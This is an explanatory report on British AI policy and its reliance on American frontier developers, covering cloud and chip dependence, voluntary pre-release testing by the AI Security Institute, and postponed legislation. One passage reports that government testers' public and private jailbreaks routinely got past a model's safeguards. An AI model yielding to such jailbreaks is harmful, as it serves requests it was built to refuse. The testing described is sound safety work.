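# British AI Policy and Its Dependence on American Frontier Developers

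## What Britain relies on American AI companies for, and what British law covers

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They power products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which answer questions, write text and computer code, and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Many other products are built on them, as the Economics Observatory's *The rise of artificial intelligence* points out, so a country without its own frontier models ends up building on models developed elsewhere.

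A company that trains such models is a frontier developer. A House of Commons committee questioned four such developers, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, when it began an inquiry into AI safety in October 2026, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The first three have their headquarters in the United States. Google DeepMind began in London and is still based there, but Google bought it in 2014, and it now belongs to Google's Californian parent company, Alphabet.

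Britain depends on these companies in four ways: it uses their models, runs AI on American cloud services and chips, tests models before release, and attracts American investment and trade. These differ a good deal in who could end the supply and how soon Britain would feel the effects.

### Using the models

By June 2026, about 35% of British businesses with ten or more employees used some form of AI, up from about 12% in autumn 2023, according to the Office for National Statistics. Among businesses with 250 or more employees, the share was 49%. The survey counts any AI technology, so the share using frontier models is probably lower.

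Koopman (2026), in *GOV.UK founder warns Britain is 'dangerously dependent' on foreign AI*, reported from ONS figures that only 12% of businesses using AI developed their own, while 45% relied on free software and 43% bought external or ready-made software. The ONS also noted that the leading model providers are American, which means that British companies mostly license the technology rather than own it.

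A developer can close an account or stop serving a country, subject to whatever notice its contracts require. The American government can impose an export control, a legal restriction on supplying a technology to other countries or to foreign nationals. Either could take effect very fast, because most frontier models run on servers that the developer controls and customers use them over the internet. In June 2026 an American order took two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline. eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence* reports that the Commons science committee cited the restrictions on Anthropic's models, and later limits on OpenAI's, as evidence that Britain "may not be able to count on its allies" for such technology.

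If an American company withdrew its model, the easiest substitute would be another American model, but this would not work if the US government restricted them all. The alternative is an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's continuing consent. The developer cannot recall a copy that is already on a British computer, though it can decline to publish the next version. Many open-weight models are Chinese. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) describes open-weight models as easy to adopt and difficult to control once released, so a British organisation that uses them to avoid depending on American developers takes on different risks. They also supply only part of what policymakers call sovereign capability, a state's ability to keep using, running or building AI without the consent of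 another state or a foreign company. Open-weight models help Britain use and run AI, but do not give anyone there the skills to build the next frontier model.

Public bodies also spend heavily on American technology, though the best available count covers a much wider market than frontier AI. *UK Public Sector AI Procurement Tracker* (Piggott, 2026), published by the procurement data company Tussell, lists 2,224 public AI contracts worth £5.2 billion between January 2018 and 12 October 2026. American-based firms won £2.28 billion of this, about 44%, and British-based firms won just under £2.2 billion. A few months earlier, the American lead had been close to £1 billion.

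The near-tie is weak evidence of independence. Tussell searched contract titles and descriptions for AI keywords, then sorted suppliers by the nationality of their ultimate owner, so a British consultancy that installs an American model counts as British. A single Met Office supercomputing contract with Microsoft, from 2021, accounts for £1 billion of the American total. Microsoft, Palantir, IBM and Hewlett Packard Enterprise together hold about £2.1 billion, more than nine-tenths of the American share. None of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google is among the ten largest suppliers, while Hochtief, a German construction group, is fourth. These contracts are mostly for building and running the state's computing, so they are a poor guide to whose models officials use on it.

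### Cloud services and chips

AI needs compute, meaning the specialised chips and data centres that train and run the models. British organisations increasingly rent computing from cloud providers instead of owning the machines. The *Cloud Services Market Investigation* (2025), by Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), found that British customers spent £10.5 billion on cloud services in 2024, and that this spending had grown by nearly 30% a year since 2020.

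The regulator published market shares as ranges, covering Britain and the European Economic Area together:

| Share of supply, 2024 | Microsoft | Amazon Web Services | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure (processing, storage, networking) | 30–40% | 30–40% | 5–10% |
| Platforms (tools to build and run applications) | 20–30% | 10–20% | 5–10% |

In Britain, Amazon and Microsoft each receive up to 40% of customer spending on cloud computing, according to the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026). These shares cover all cloud computing, of which AI is still a modest part. In 2025 the regulator found that AI had not yet materially changed competition in the cloud. It also found that the same three companies were strong in AI computing and their rivals significantly weaker, so British providers are unlikely to have a larger share of AI computing than of the cloud as a whole.

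Microsoft, Amazon or Google could suspend a customer, and the American government could order them to. Nothing suggests that any of the companies wants to lose such a profitable market, but a suspended customer would need a long time to replace its provider. The CMA found that fewer than 1% of customers switch provider in a year. Providers charge fees for moving data out, their systems have different features and interfaces, and customers' staff often know only one provider's systems. The low switching rate in normal times does not prove that customers couldn't move in an emergency, but most of these obstacles would remain, and customers would also have to queue for the remaining suppliers' capacity.

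American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of the specialised chips that AI runs on, and the United States has used export controls since 2022 to keep the most advanced ones from China. If it did the same to Britain, the chips already installed in British data centres would keep working, but a shortage would build up over years as they aged and demand grew. In 2026 the British government announced a £1.1 billion hardware plan, partly to reduce this exposure. But a British data centre cannot run a model if the developer keeps its parameters in the United States, so having compute does not guarantee access to the models, as eWeek observed of the science committee's argument.

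### Testing before release

The British state also depends on frontier developers to learn what upcoming AI models can do. The AI Security Institute (AISI), which the government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities. Much of its value comes from pre-release testing, in which outsiders examine a model before its developer releases it to customers. Its American counterpart is a testing centre in the US Commerce Department, known as CAISI and later as CAISSI.

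AISI gets access to models by agreement with developers, who can refuse or withdraw it. It has no statutory power to require a developer to hand over a model or information for testing. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, wrote that the institute relies on the companies' goodwill and that changing this would take legislation. They credit its pre-release work with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. This skilled testing gives developers a reason to keep cooperating.

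A developer can end the arrangement by not sending the next model. In September, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. The White House had asked developers to withhold new models from British testers until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days.

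AISI could still test a model after its release, as any customer can. It would find many flaws that way, but only once the public has the model and the developer has less reason to delay. For an open-weight model, that could be too late. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the institute put more of its effort into other work, such as Inspect, its free testing software, which other countries' institutes already use. AISI would then be less exposed if a developer refused it early access, but ministers would still not learn what an unreleased model can do.

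### Investment and trade

Britain also wants investment from American companies and access to the American market for its own exporters. Growth figures show some of what is at stake. Reuters' *AI boom is starting to show in UK economy's performance* (2026) reports that the economy grew by 0.4% in the second quarter of 2026, that the information and communications sector supplied almost half of that growth, and that investment in computer hardware surged. These figures indicate the size of the AI boom but not how much of it comes from American investment, because they do not separate American investors from others.

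American companies can shelve a planned data centre within weeks, but they cannot easily move one they have built. The American government can also raise tariffs on British goods unrelated to AI. Other investors might replace some of the lost investment, but exporters would struggle to replace the United States, Britain's largest single trading partner, quickly enough to matter to a minister. Losing investment or trade would not stop British users' AI models from running, but it matters to AI policy because the prospect can influence decisions about British rules long before any loss occurs.

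### What British law covers

Britain has no statute on frontier AI. In its 2024 manifesto, the Labour Party promised one that would set binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models. The government had not introduced it by October 2026, according to *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026).

Ministers have preferred to regulate AI at the point of use, leaving existing regulators to police its use in their own fields. Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, gave that answer as a minister when asked whether AISI would get statutory powers. In January 2026, the government was asked what it could do to delay or prohibit the release of a model that AISI thought likely to help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Narayan (2026), replying as AI minister in *Artificial Intelligence*, named no power to stop a release.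 The reply mentioned the Procurement Act 2023, which can keep risky suppliers out of public contracts, along with laws on chemical and biological incidents and AISI's partnership with the developers.

Many laws apply once an organisation uses AI. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) describes them as patchy and confused, with many regulators and no single body to co-ordinate them. The committee also objected that large developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that deploy their systems. British organisations that deploy American systems therefore bear much of the legal risk, although the design decisions are made abroad.

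Online safety law comes closest to regulating the models themselves. The Online Safety Act 2023 covers a chatbot that counts as a search service or lets users share content with each other, but not one that only draws answers from its underlying model, as two ministers explained (Hanson and Levitt, *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*, March 2026). Section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets the Secretary of State close this gap by regulations. These could impose safety duties on AI services and give Ofcom, the communications regulator, powers to demand information and levy fines. They could also apply to services provided from abroad that have links with the United Kingdom.

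The power, though, covers only illegal AI-generated content and the use of AI services to commit or facilitate the Online Safety Act's "priority offences". It also defines an AI service as an internet service, so it would seem to exclude models that developers have not yet released, which AISI wants to examine. Ministers had not used the power by mid-October 2026. They must report to Parliament on progress by 31 December unless they lay draft regulations first.

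Competition law is stronger. Under its digital markets regime, the CMA can give a company "strategic market status" and then impose binding rules on its conduct. In July 2025 its cloud inquiry recommended that the CMA prioritise investigating whether to give Microsoft and Amazon that status. In March 2026 the CMA's board instead accepted voluntary steps on cloud services, including an end to data-transfer fees for British customers who switch provider, and decided to formally investigate only Microsoft's business software. That investigation began in May. By October, according to the CMA's *Business software and cloud services* (2026), it had proposed giving Microsoft the status for that software and thought that both companies could do more on cloud.

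### Three limits on British rules

It is easy to run together three different reasons why Britain might not control a frontier developer.

One is a lack of legal reach, where either no British authority has the power to give the order or none could enforce it against a company abroad. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee overstated this when it wrote that most of the advanced models come from American and Chinese firms "outwith the UK's jurisdictional reach". Parliament has just allowed for rules on overseas AI services, the CMA already regulates American technology companies, and Google DeepMind has its staff and offices in London. Much of the gap exists because Parliament has not legislated. Enforcement is harder, since a fine is difficult to collect from a company with few British assets, and the remaining sanction is to block its service in the UK.

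That sanction would be hard to use because Britain has no frontier model of its own to offer the businesses that would lose theirs. A statutory access power also would not give Britain a model that the American government had forbidden a developer to share. The developer would face conflicting legal orders and would probably obey the government that could do it more harm.

The last limit is the political consequences of acting. Britain may have both the power and the means to act, but hold back because ministers expect tariffs, lost investment or an end to voluntary access. One way to avoid these consequences is regulatory alignment, which means writing domestic rules that match, or don't conflict with, those of another jurisdiction. This limit is the hardest to show, because governments seldom announce that they have given way, and an unused power proves little by itself. The power over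 AI services was only months old when the Commons Library noted that nobody had used it. The CMA said it generally prefers voluntary steps because they work quickly, and it also cited a government steer towards growth. Better evidence would be a change in a British plan after a demand from Washington, while the law and the technology stayed much the same.

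## 2023 and 2024: testing by agreement instead of by law

In 2023 British ministers decided not to legislate for frontier AI, and the reasons they gave in public were domestic. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set out its plan in a March white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. According to the law firm Freshfields' *UK staying the course on pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, the government rejected a wide-ranging act like the European Union's and left existing regulators to handle AI in their own sectors.

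In the white paper, the government did expect to introduce one modest law, which would have required regulators to have "due regard" to principles such as safety, transparency and fairness. That autumn it left the law out of its programme for the new parliamentary session, and in December the Commons science committee asked the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, why. Her main argument, in the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), was that the next models would arrive within six months, while a bill takes about a year to pass. She also thought that ministers needed to understand the risks better before writing rules, and that rushed rules could stifle innovation. A single AI regulator, she argued, would be slow to set up and would duplicate the work of others, since AI is used in every sector.

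Greg Clark, the committee's chair, asked how a one-clause bill telling regulators to heed the government's own principles could stifle innovation. Donelan replied that it would be "very peculiar" to legislate on that aspect alone, which didn't really answer the question. Donelan's argument about time was better, but it only justified a delay. Donelan estimated that a bill introduced that month could become law around the end of 2024, and accepted that every country would have to legislate eventually.

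Fear of American retaliation was not among these reasons. Donelan mentioned that the vast majority of the companies were based in America, but only to say that American interest in AI safety was helpful. She also did not treat the lack of a British frontier model as a problem to solve. When a committee member asked whether new public computing power was a first step towards a sovereign large language model, she said no, and that the priority was to use AI well in public services.

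In its February 2024 response to the consultation on the white paper, the government acknowledged that relying on existing regulators left a gap. According to the law firm DAC Beachcroft's account of the response, highly capable general-purpose systems were potentially among the riskiest kinds of AI but were the least regulated. Existing rules mostly apply once someone puts a system to use, whereas some of the risk arises while a developer is building the model. The government said that any binding requirements would aim to fill this gap and planned an update by the end of the year, but it lost the general election in July.

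### Bletchley and the founding of AISI

In the meantime the government relied on promises from the companies. In June 2023 Sunak announced that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI would give British researchers early access to new models, as Morrison reported in *Rishi Sunak touts UK AI safety research at London Tech Week*. The researchers worked for the Frontier AI Taskforce, a new government team with £100 million in initial funding.

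That November, Sunak hosted an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Every country present, including the United States and China, signed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*. It gives frontier developers "a particularly strong responsibility" for making their systems safe, through testing and other "appropriate measures". It also encourages them to be open about their plans, but leaves them to decide what is appropriate.

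Ten countries, the European Union and ten companies discussed testing by governments in a smaller meeting on the second day. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, called the result a "landmark agreement" to work together on testing new models before release. A week later, a minister went further and told Parliament that Britain had secured "an agreement on Government-led testing pre-deployment of the models" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit*, 2023).

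The published text, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), is much milder. The participants "recognised the importance" of governments and developers collaborating on tests. Governments acknowledged that they had a growing role in making sure outsiders evaluate frontier models "developed within their countries". They also said they would "plan" to share results with other countries where a model was due to be deployed, if they could do so securely. The text does not oblige any company to give a model to any government.

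The words "developed within their countries" put Britain in a weak position because they gave Washington the clearest role in testing American models. Under the text, other governments kept responsibility for protecting their citizens from models deployed in their countries, so Britain could still legislate, but it gained no right to see a model early. Sunak accurately called Britain's access "privileged" when he thanked the companies for agreeing to deepen it. Bracknell News reported in *AI Safety Institute will make UK global hub, Rishi Sunak says* that he expected "binding requirements" would probably be necessary one day, but thought it was time to move quickly without laws.

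At the summit the government turned the taskforce's research team into the AI Safety Institute, which became the AI Security Institute in 2025. The government's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), makes a good case for such a body. The companies that built the most advanced models did most of the testing themselves, and nobody outside could verify the results. Some national security tests also require secret knowledge that only governments have.

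According to the paper, AISI was "not a regulator", its evaluations were not pass/fail tests, and it would "not hold responsibility for any release decisions". Its access to the companies' systems was also uncertain: they had promised the taskforce priority access, and the government would now "seek" the same for AISI.

### The promises of April and May 2024

The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute (US AISI), which later became CAISI, in the same week as the summit. On 1 April 2024 the two governments signed a memorandum of understanding on how the institutes would work together. *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the UK government's published summary of the memorandum, says that the institutes "intend" to develop a shared approach to evaluating models, explore staff exchanges, and "perform at least one joint testing exercise on a publicly accessible model". They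 would share information "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts".

The part of the memorandum about publicly accessible models gave Britain no new access, since anyone can test those models. The reference to contracts meant that a developer's confidentiality terms could stop one institute from passing results to the other. The practical benefit was that two small teams could divide the work and learn from each other's methods, and a developer might find one joint exercise less burdensome than two separate ones.

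On 21 May 2024, at a second summit in Seoul, 16 companies agreed to voluntary commitments, and others joined later. According to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The framework had to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. If a company could not keep the risks below those thresholds, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

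This was firmer than anything the companies had agreed to in the Bletchley text, but each company would define its own thresholds and judge whether it had crossed them. Governments appear mainly as advisers. A company's risk assessments "should consider" outside evaluations "as appropriate", for example by its "home government", defined as the government of the country where it has its headquarters. None of the 16 companies had its headquarters in Britain, and nine, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, were American. Like the Bletchley text, the Seoul commitments gave the American government a role in testing these companies' models that Britain did not have, more than two years before the September 2026 dispute over which country should test first.

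### Did the companies give access?

By the Seoul summit, there were already doubts about whether the companies were keeping their earlier promises. In February 2024 the Financial Times reported that developers wanted to know how long AISI's tests would take and what would happen if it found a fault. According to China Daily's account of the story, people close to the companies stressed that no law required the companies to change or delay a product because of the results. The government told the Financial Times that it would expect developers to take "any relevant action ahead of launching", according to MSPoweruser's *Tech giants like Microsoft, OpenAI want clearer rules for AI models*. Google DeepMind said it was working with the institute on evaluations and best practice. OpenAI and Meta declined to comment.

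On 17 April Greg Clark asked Donelan in the Commons whether the institute had seen the models developers were about to release, and whether developers had made the changes it requested. Donelan answered that the institute was testing models before and after release, but that the names of those models were "highly commercially sensitive information" (Parallel Parliament, *Oral Answers to Questions*, 2024). MPs therefore could not check whether the arrangement was working.

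Later that month, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, Politico reported that three of the four major developers that had agreed to open their systems for early testing had not yet done so. When Computer Weekly asked Donelan's department whether voluntary commitments were enough, the department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

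On 28 May the Commons science committee expressed "major concern" about AISI's access, Research Professional News reported. It also called on the next government to name any developer that had refused access in contravention of the Bletchley agreement, as Rowe noted in *MPs on AI*. But "contravention" is too strong, because a developer could comply with the text the government published without ever sending AISI a model. The companies may have promised more in private, but if so, the public could not know what they had promised or which of them had broken their word.

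Access then improved. In June 2024 Anthropic said that it had given AISI its new model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, before release, and that AISI had shared its results with the American institute, according to ITPro's *Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet AI model*. By November AISI had tested 16 models, including one from OpenAI, as Hersey (2024) reported in *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*. That total overstates the early access companies gave, because AISI also tested models that were already public, as it had in April, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*.

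Officials told Hersey that developers came forward because the institute was "world leading". That is plausible, since by May 2024 AISI had more than 30 technical researchers and had announced an office in San Francisco, near several of the developers. However, the testers' skill gives a company little reason to cooperate when it is in a hurry or expects bad results.

### How a test before release worked

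The best public record of voluntary access comes from two tests that the British and American institutes ran together in late 2024. They tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October, and OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December. Much more capable models have since replaced both, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest.

The developer gave testers access to a version of the model for a "limited period", according to the technical report on Claude by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), which does not give the number of days. The testers' software sent prompts to the model and read its output. This method lets a developer have a model tested without handing over a copy of its parameters.

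The version tested could also differ from the one customers would get. The early version of o1 lacked some of the safeguards planned for the public release and had trouble using software tools and formatting its answers, according to the o1 report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024). The testers adapted their software to help the model recover from errors, and warned that a version better at using tools might score higher.

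Staff first ran the model on a practice set of tasks, checked the results for faults in the prompts or test environment that might have held the model back, and fixed them. They then ran the full set of tests. In o1's case some faults remained, so they returned to the practice tasks and then ran the full set again.

In many of the tests the model worked as an agent, carrying out a task step by step on an isolated virtual computer. At each step the software sent the model a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of its actions so far. The model proposed an action, and the software carried it out and added the result to the next prompt. In the American hacking test, o1 had ten attempts at each of 40 challenges, with up to 100 messages per attempt. A challenge counted as solved if any attempt succeeded, because someone who can easily check whether an attempt has worked can keep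 trying until one does.

Each institute ran its own tests and compared the new model with several that were already public. The table gives the new model's score, with the best comparison model's score in brackets.

| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| American: 40 public hacking challenges | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
| British: "apprentice"-level hacking tasks | 36% (29%) | 46% (46%) |
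| American: improving machine-learning models | 57% (48%) | 48% (49%) |
| British: software engineering | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |
| British: general reasoning | 47% (35%) | 57% (58%) |

The Claude scores come from US AISI and UK AISI's summary, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. Most of the o1 scores come from the companion summary, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. The table takes o1's score on the apprentice-level tasks from the technical report, while the o1 summary gives only 36%.

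Many of the differences are too small to mean much. On the American hacking challenges, Claude's shortfall of 2.5 percentage points equals one challenge. o1 showed the clearest new ability by solving three cryptography challenges that none of the comparison models had solved. In biology, Claude did worse than human experts on most of the American institute's multiple-choice questions, but it beat them on questions about DNA and protein sequences when it could use specialist software.

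The more worrying results were about safeguards, which the institutes tested only on Claude. The American institute tried public "jailbreaks", inputs designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse, and most of them got past the built-in safeguards. The British institute also used private jailbreaks and found that it could routinely get past the safeguards. Both institutes noted that other companies' models had the same weakness.

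Anthropic and OpenAI received the findings before they released the models, but the public had to wait until four weeks after Claude's release and 13 days after o1's. Experts from two American agencies, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, helped with the hacking tests on o1. The British institute published no biology findings for either model.

If the testers had found a serious danger, they could have told the developer and ministers. Ministers could then have pressed the company to hold the model back, but they had no power to order it to. Both technical reports warn against treating the results as a sign that a model is "safe or appropriate for release". They give good reasons for this caution, since the tests covered only a few areas and users with more time would probably get more out of the models. But it also meant that a developer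 could receive bad results and release the model without contradicting anything the institutes had said. The testers did not find either new model much more dangerous than those already on the market, so the tests did not show how a company would respond if urged to delay a release.

### Labour's promise of binding rules

Labour came to power in July 2024, having promised binding rules for frontier developers in its manifesto. The King's Speech that month, which set out the government's legislative plans, committed more vaguely to seeking "appropriate legislation", but no bill followed that year. In November Hersey reported that the promised law would underpin AISI's powers and help the institute work with more companies.

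At the time, such a law could seem compatible with American cooperation. President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the federal government, so a British duty to cooperate with testers would have resembled a rule the companies already faced at home. Donelan had described the two countries' policies as complementary and quoted American officials as saying that they were working "in lockstep". The memorandum of April 2024 even mentioned the prospect of "increasing alignment over time". Ministers could also present the law as making the companies' promises binding, although a statutory right to see unreleased models would have gone well beyond what the companies had published.

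The plan therefore depended on the US government continuing to want something similar. A new president could revoke Biden's executive order without Congress, and Donald Trump had campaigned on a promise to do that. He won the election on 5 November 2024, two weeks before the institutes published their results on Claude.

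## January to August 2025: Britain moves toward Washington's position

Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, ending developers' duty to report safety tests. A British law making American developers cooperate with testers would then have required more of them than their own government did.

Labour had described that law in fairly modest terms. In December 2024 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, told the Commons science committee that it would turn the companies' existing voluntary code into law and make AISI an arm's-length body, separate from his department. According to the UK Parliament transcript, he said he was "not changing the voluntary code itself". Trump's repeal alone did not change what ministers said in public. Two weeks after it, on 3 February 2025, Kyle (2025) was still promising Parliament "binding requirements" on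 "the handful of companies" that build the most powerful systems.

On 11 February Vice President JD Vance explained the new American policy at the AI Action Summit in Paris, the successor to the Bletchley and Seoul meetings. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He warned that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry", and invited other countries to follow the American model if it suited them. Responding to reports that foreign governments were considering "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, he said America "cannot and will not accept that", according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He cited the European Union's rules on online content and data protection as examples, but no British proposals.

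### The Paris declaration

About 60 countries, including France, China and India, signed a declaration at the summit in favour of "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI, but Britain and the United States did not. According to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, the British government agreed with much of the text but thought it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and avoided the harder questions about national security.

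The United States declined to give its reasons, the Law Gazette reported. According to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, the US reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateral cooperation and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. If so, its complaint was nearly the opposite of Britain's, which was that the text did not go far enough.

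Downing Street denied that it was following the Americans. "This isn't about the US," a spokesperson told the BBC. Keir Starmer's spokesperson also said that they were "not aware of the US reasons or position", according to Silicon UK's *US, UK Refuse To Sign AI Declaration*. That may have been literally true, but Vance's speech left little doubt about the general American view.

People who worried about AI risks also found the text weak, which makes the British explanation more plausible. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on those risks, urged countries not to sign it, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the summit a "missed opportunity". But Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, told the BBC that it was difficult to find anything in the declaration that the government disagreed with, and Britain had earlier promoted the Bletchley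 Declaration, which was also vague.

Britain also lost little by refusing to sign. The declaration contained few concrete commitments, so Britain gave up no rule or power by staying out. It also avoided siding with the European Union against Washington in the week that Trump decided on new steel and aluminium tariffs. But Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact thought the government risked undercutting its "hard-won credibility" on AI safety.

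### AISI's new name and remit

Three days later, at the Munich Security Conference, Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute gained a team to work with the Home Office on studying criminal misuse of AI, according to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. DIGIT reported that the institute would also work more closely with national security bodies, including the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory.

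Kyle described the remit in a letter to Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the science committee (UK Parliament, *Letter AI Security Institute*, 2025). AISI would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech", which Kyle said others were addressing.

Ministers presented the change as continuity. Kyle (2025) told Parliament that the new name reflected the priorities the team had "always focused on", and Computer Weekly quoted him as saying that the institute's work "won't change". The subjects of the joint tests of late 2024 support this claim. But the government had also promised to tackle wider harms through the institute, and a critic quoted by UKAuthority was "deeply concerned" that bias was now explicitly excluded.

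The excluded subjects resembled those Vance had raised in Paris, where he said that AI must stay free from "ideological bias" and that American AI would not become a tool for "authoritarian censorship". Vance meant political slant, whereas the British critics worried about unequal treatment of different groups. Even so, the narrower remit kept AISI away from the topics most likely to start a quarrel with the new administration. No minister gave that as a reason, and Kyle cited public expectations in his letter instead. The American institute also dropped "safety" from its name later that year, becoming the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

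Renaming the institute did nothing for its access to models. Both the arm's-length status and any statutory power still depended on the bill.

### Two postponements of the AI bill

On the day of Vance's speech, the science minister, Patrick Vallance, repeated the commitment to legislate on frontier models and to put AISI on a statutory footing when he appeared before the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee (transcript, *Work of the Science Minister*, 2025). An MP asked whether Trump's repeal of Biden's order had affected the drafting. "There is no Bill at the moment," Vallance replied, only "a series of discussions" about what it might look like, with a consultation to follow. He would not give a timetable. When the same MP asked whether the bill would strengthen pre-release testing, Vallance did not say, replying instead that it was important that the big companies wanted to work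 with AISI.

Later that month, Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months* reported that ministers had postponed the bill until the summer while they sought to align with the Trump administration, and that fear of an American backlash had delayed it repeatedly. It also reported that the bill would have required companies to give AISI their models for testing. That statutory access power would be much stronger than what Kyle had described in December, when Hersey (2024), in *UK’s AI safety code won’t be stricter when made law*, reported that developers would face no stricter conditions on safety testing. The two descriptions are hard to reconcile, and ministers had published no draft that would settle the matter.

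The plan had changed again by late April, when Vallance told lawmakers that the law would focus on artificial general intelligence, usually taken to mean AI that can match people at most intellectual work, and on superintelligence, which would far exceed them. Hersey (2025), in *UK's AI law to focus on levels of intelligence yet to exist*, took this as a sign that ministers would reserve the bill for more advanced technology than people had expected. Such a law might not have covered any model then on sale.

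The government postponed its AI bill for a second time that summer. Kyle now preferred a broader bill, covering copyright as well as safety, in the next session of Parliament, probably after May 2026, according to Board Stewardship's *UK Delays AI Rules In Favour Of Comprehensive Legislation*. On 25 June an MP asked when the government would bring forward its proposals, and the minister Chris Bryant answered that it would do so "as soon as we have" them. A week later Vallance repeated that the government preferred to regulate most AI at the point of use.

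Liz Kendall replaced Kyle in September and inherited no bill. In June 2026 the Conservative peer Lord Holmes still described the government's approach as "wait-and-see" (Hansard, 2026).

### The agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI

While the bill was delayed, Kyle signed memorandums of understanding with two of the companies it was meant to cover. He and Amodei signed the first, with Anthropic, on 13 February 2025, and the government published it the next day, when it also announced AISI's new name. He and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed the second on 21 July. The table lists the terms from the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) and *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025).

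| Subject | Anthropic, February 2025 | OpenAI, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Public services | Explore AI tools that help people find government information and services online | Look for uses across government and business, possibly including justice, defence and education |
| Work with AISI | Continue joint research on the capabilities and security risks of AI | Possibly expand the partnership, with a new programme for sharing technical information |
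| Infrastructure | Explore ways to secure the supply chain for advanced AI | Look for ways to deliver the government's plans, possibly by taking part in AI Growth Zones, areas set aside for data centres |
| Research and business | Explore scientific uses that combine Anthropic's systems with British research and data; support start-ups and universities; share data on how people use its models | Possibly develop research facilities and resources for British developers and start-ups |
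| Legal force | Voluntary and not legally binding; no effect on future procurement decisions | The same |

Neither text is binding, and they mostly list things to "explore". Neither includes a price, a deadline or a sum to be invested. The government offers a way into public services and, in Anthropic's case, some prospect of working with British data, while the companies offer tools and expertise. Neither company promises to give AISI access to a model before release, though the government needed a firm commitment on testing more than on any other subject.

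The companies that AISI tests were also becoming suppliers to the state. The government was using OpenAI's technology before its agreement with the company. *UK Deepens Ties With OpenAI to Compete With US and China* (Jackson, 2025) reported that Humphrey, a set of tools for civil servants launched in January 2025, ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o model. Kyle's department later chose Anthropic to help build an assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website, starting with advice for people looking for work. Anthropic described that project as building on the memorandum. The choice was consistent with the clause on procurement, which left the department free to choose any supplier, but months of joint work must have taught Anthropic a lot about what the department wanted. The companies' role as investors was much less developed and rested mainly on OpenAI's possible part in the Growth Zones.

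Critics saw a conflict of interest. Engadget's *OpenAI is getting closer with the UK government* suggested that regulators would be more inclined to favour OpenAI in policy decisions if it could make them dependent on its tools. Earlier in July the government had announced a similar partnership with Google DeepMind. DESIblitz (2025) reported that critics called that partnership "dangerously naive" because it could make politicians less able to regulate the companies they relied on.

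The government's answer to the charge of favouring one company is the closing clause of both agreements, under which they are voluntary and do not affect procurement. Engadget accepted that ministers remained free to take a rival's offer. That answers the charge, but a department that buys from several leading developers may be reluctant to regulate any of them. Kyle's own bill offered a partial remedy, an arm's-length AISI, which he had told the committee in December would be safe from games played by "any Minister of the day, including me". Without the bill, AISI stayed inside the department that was making the deals, although the agreements give the companies no say over its findings.

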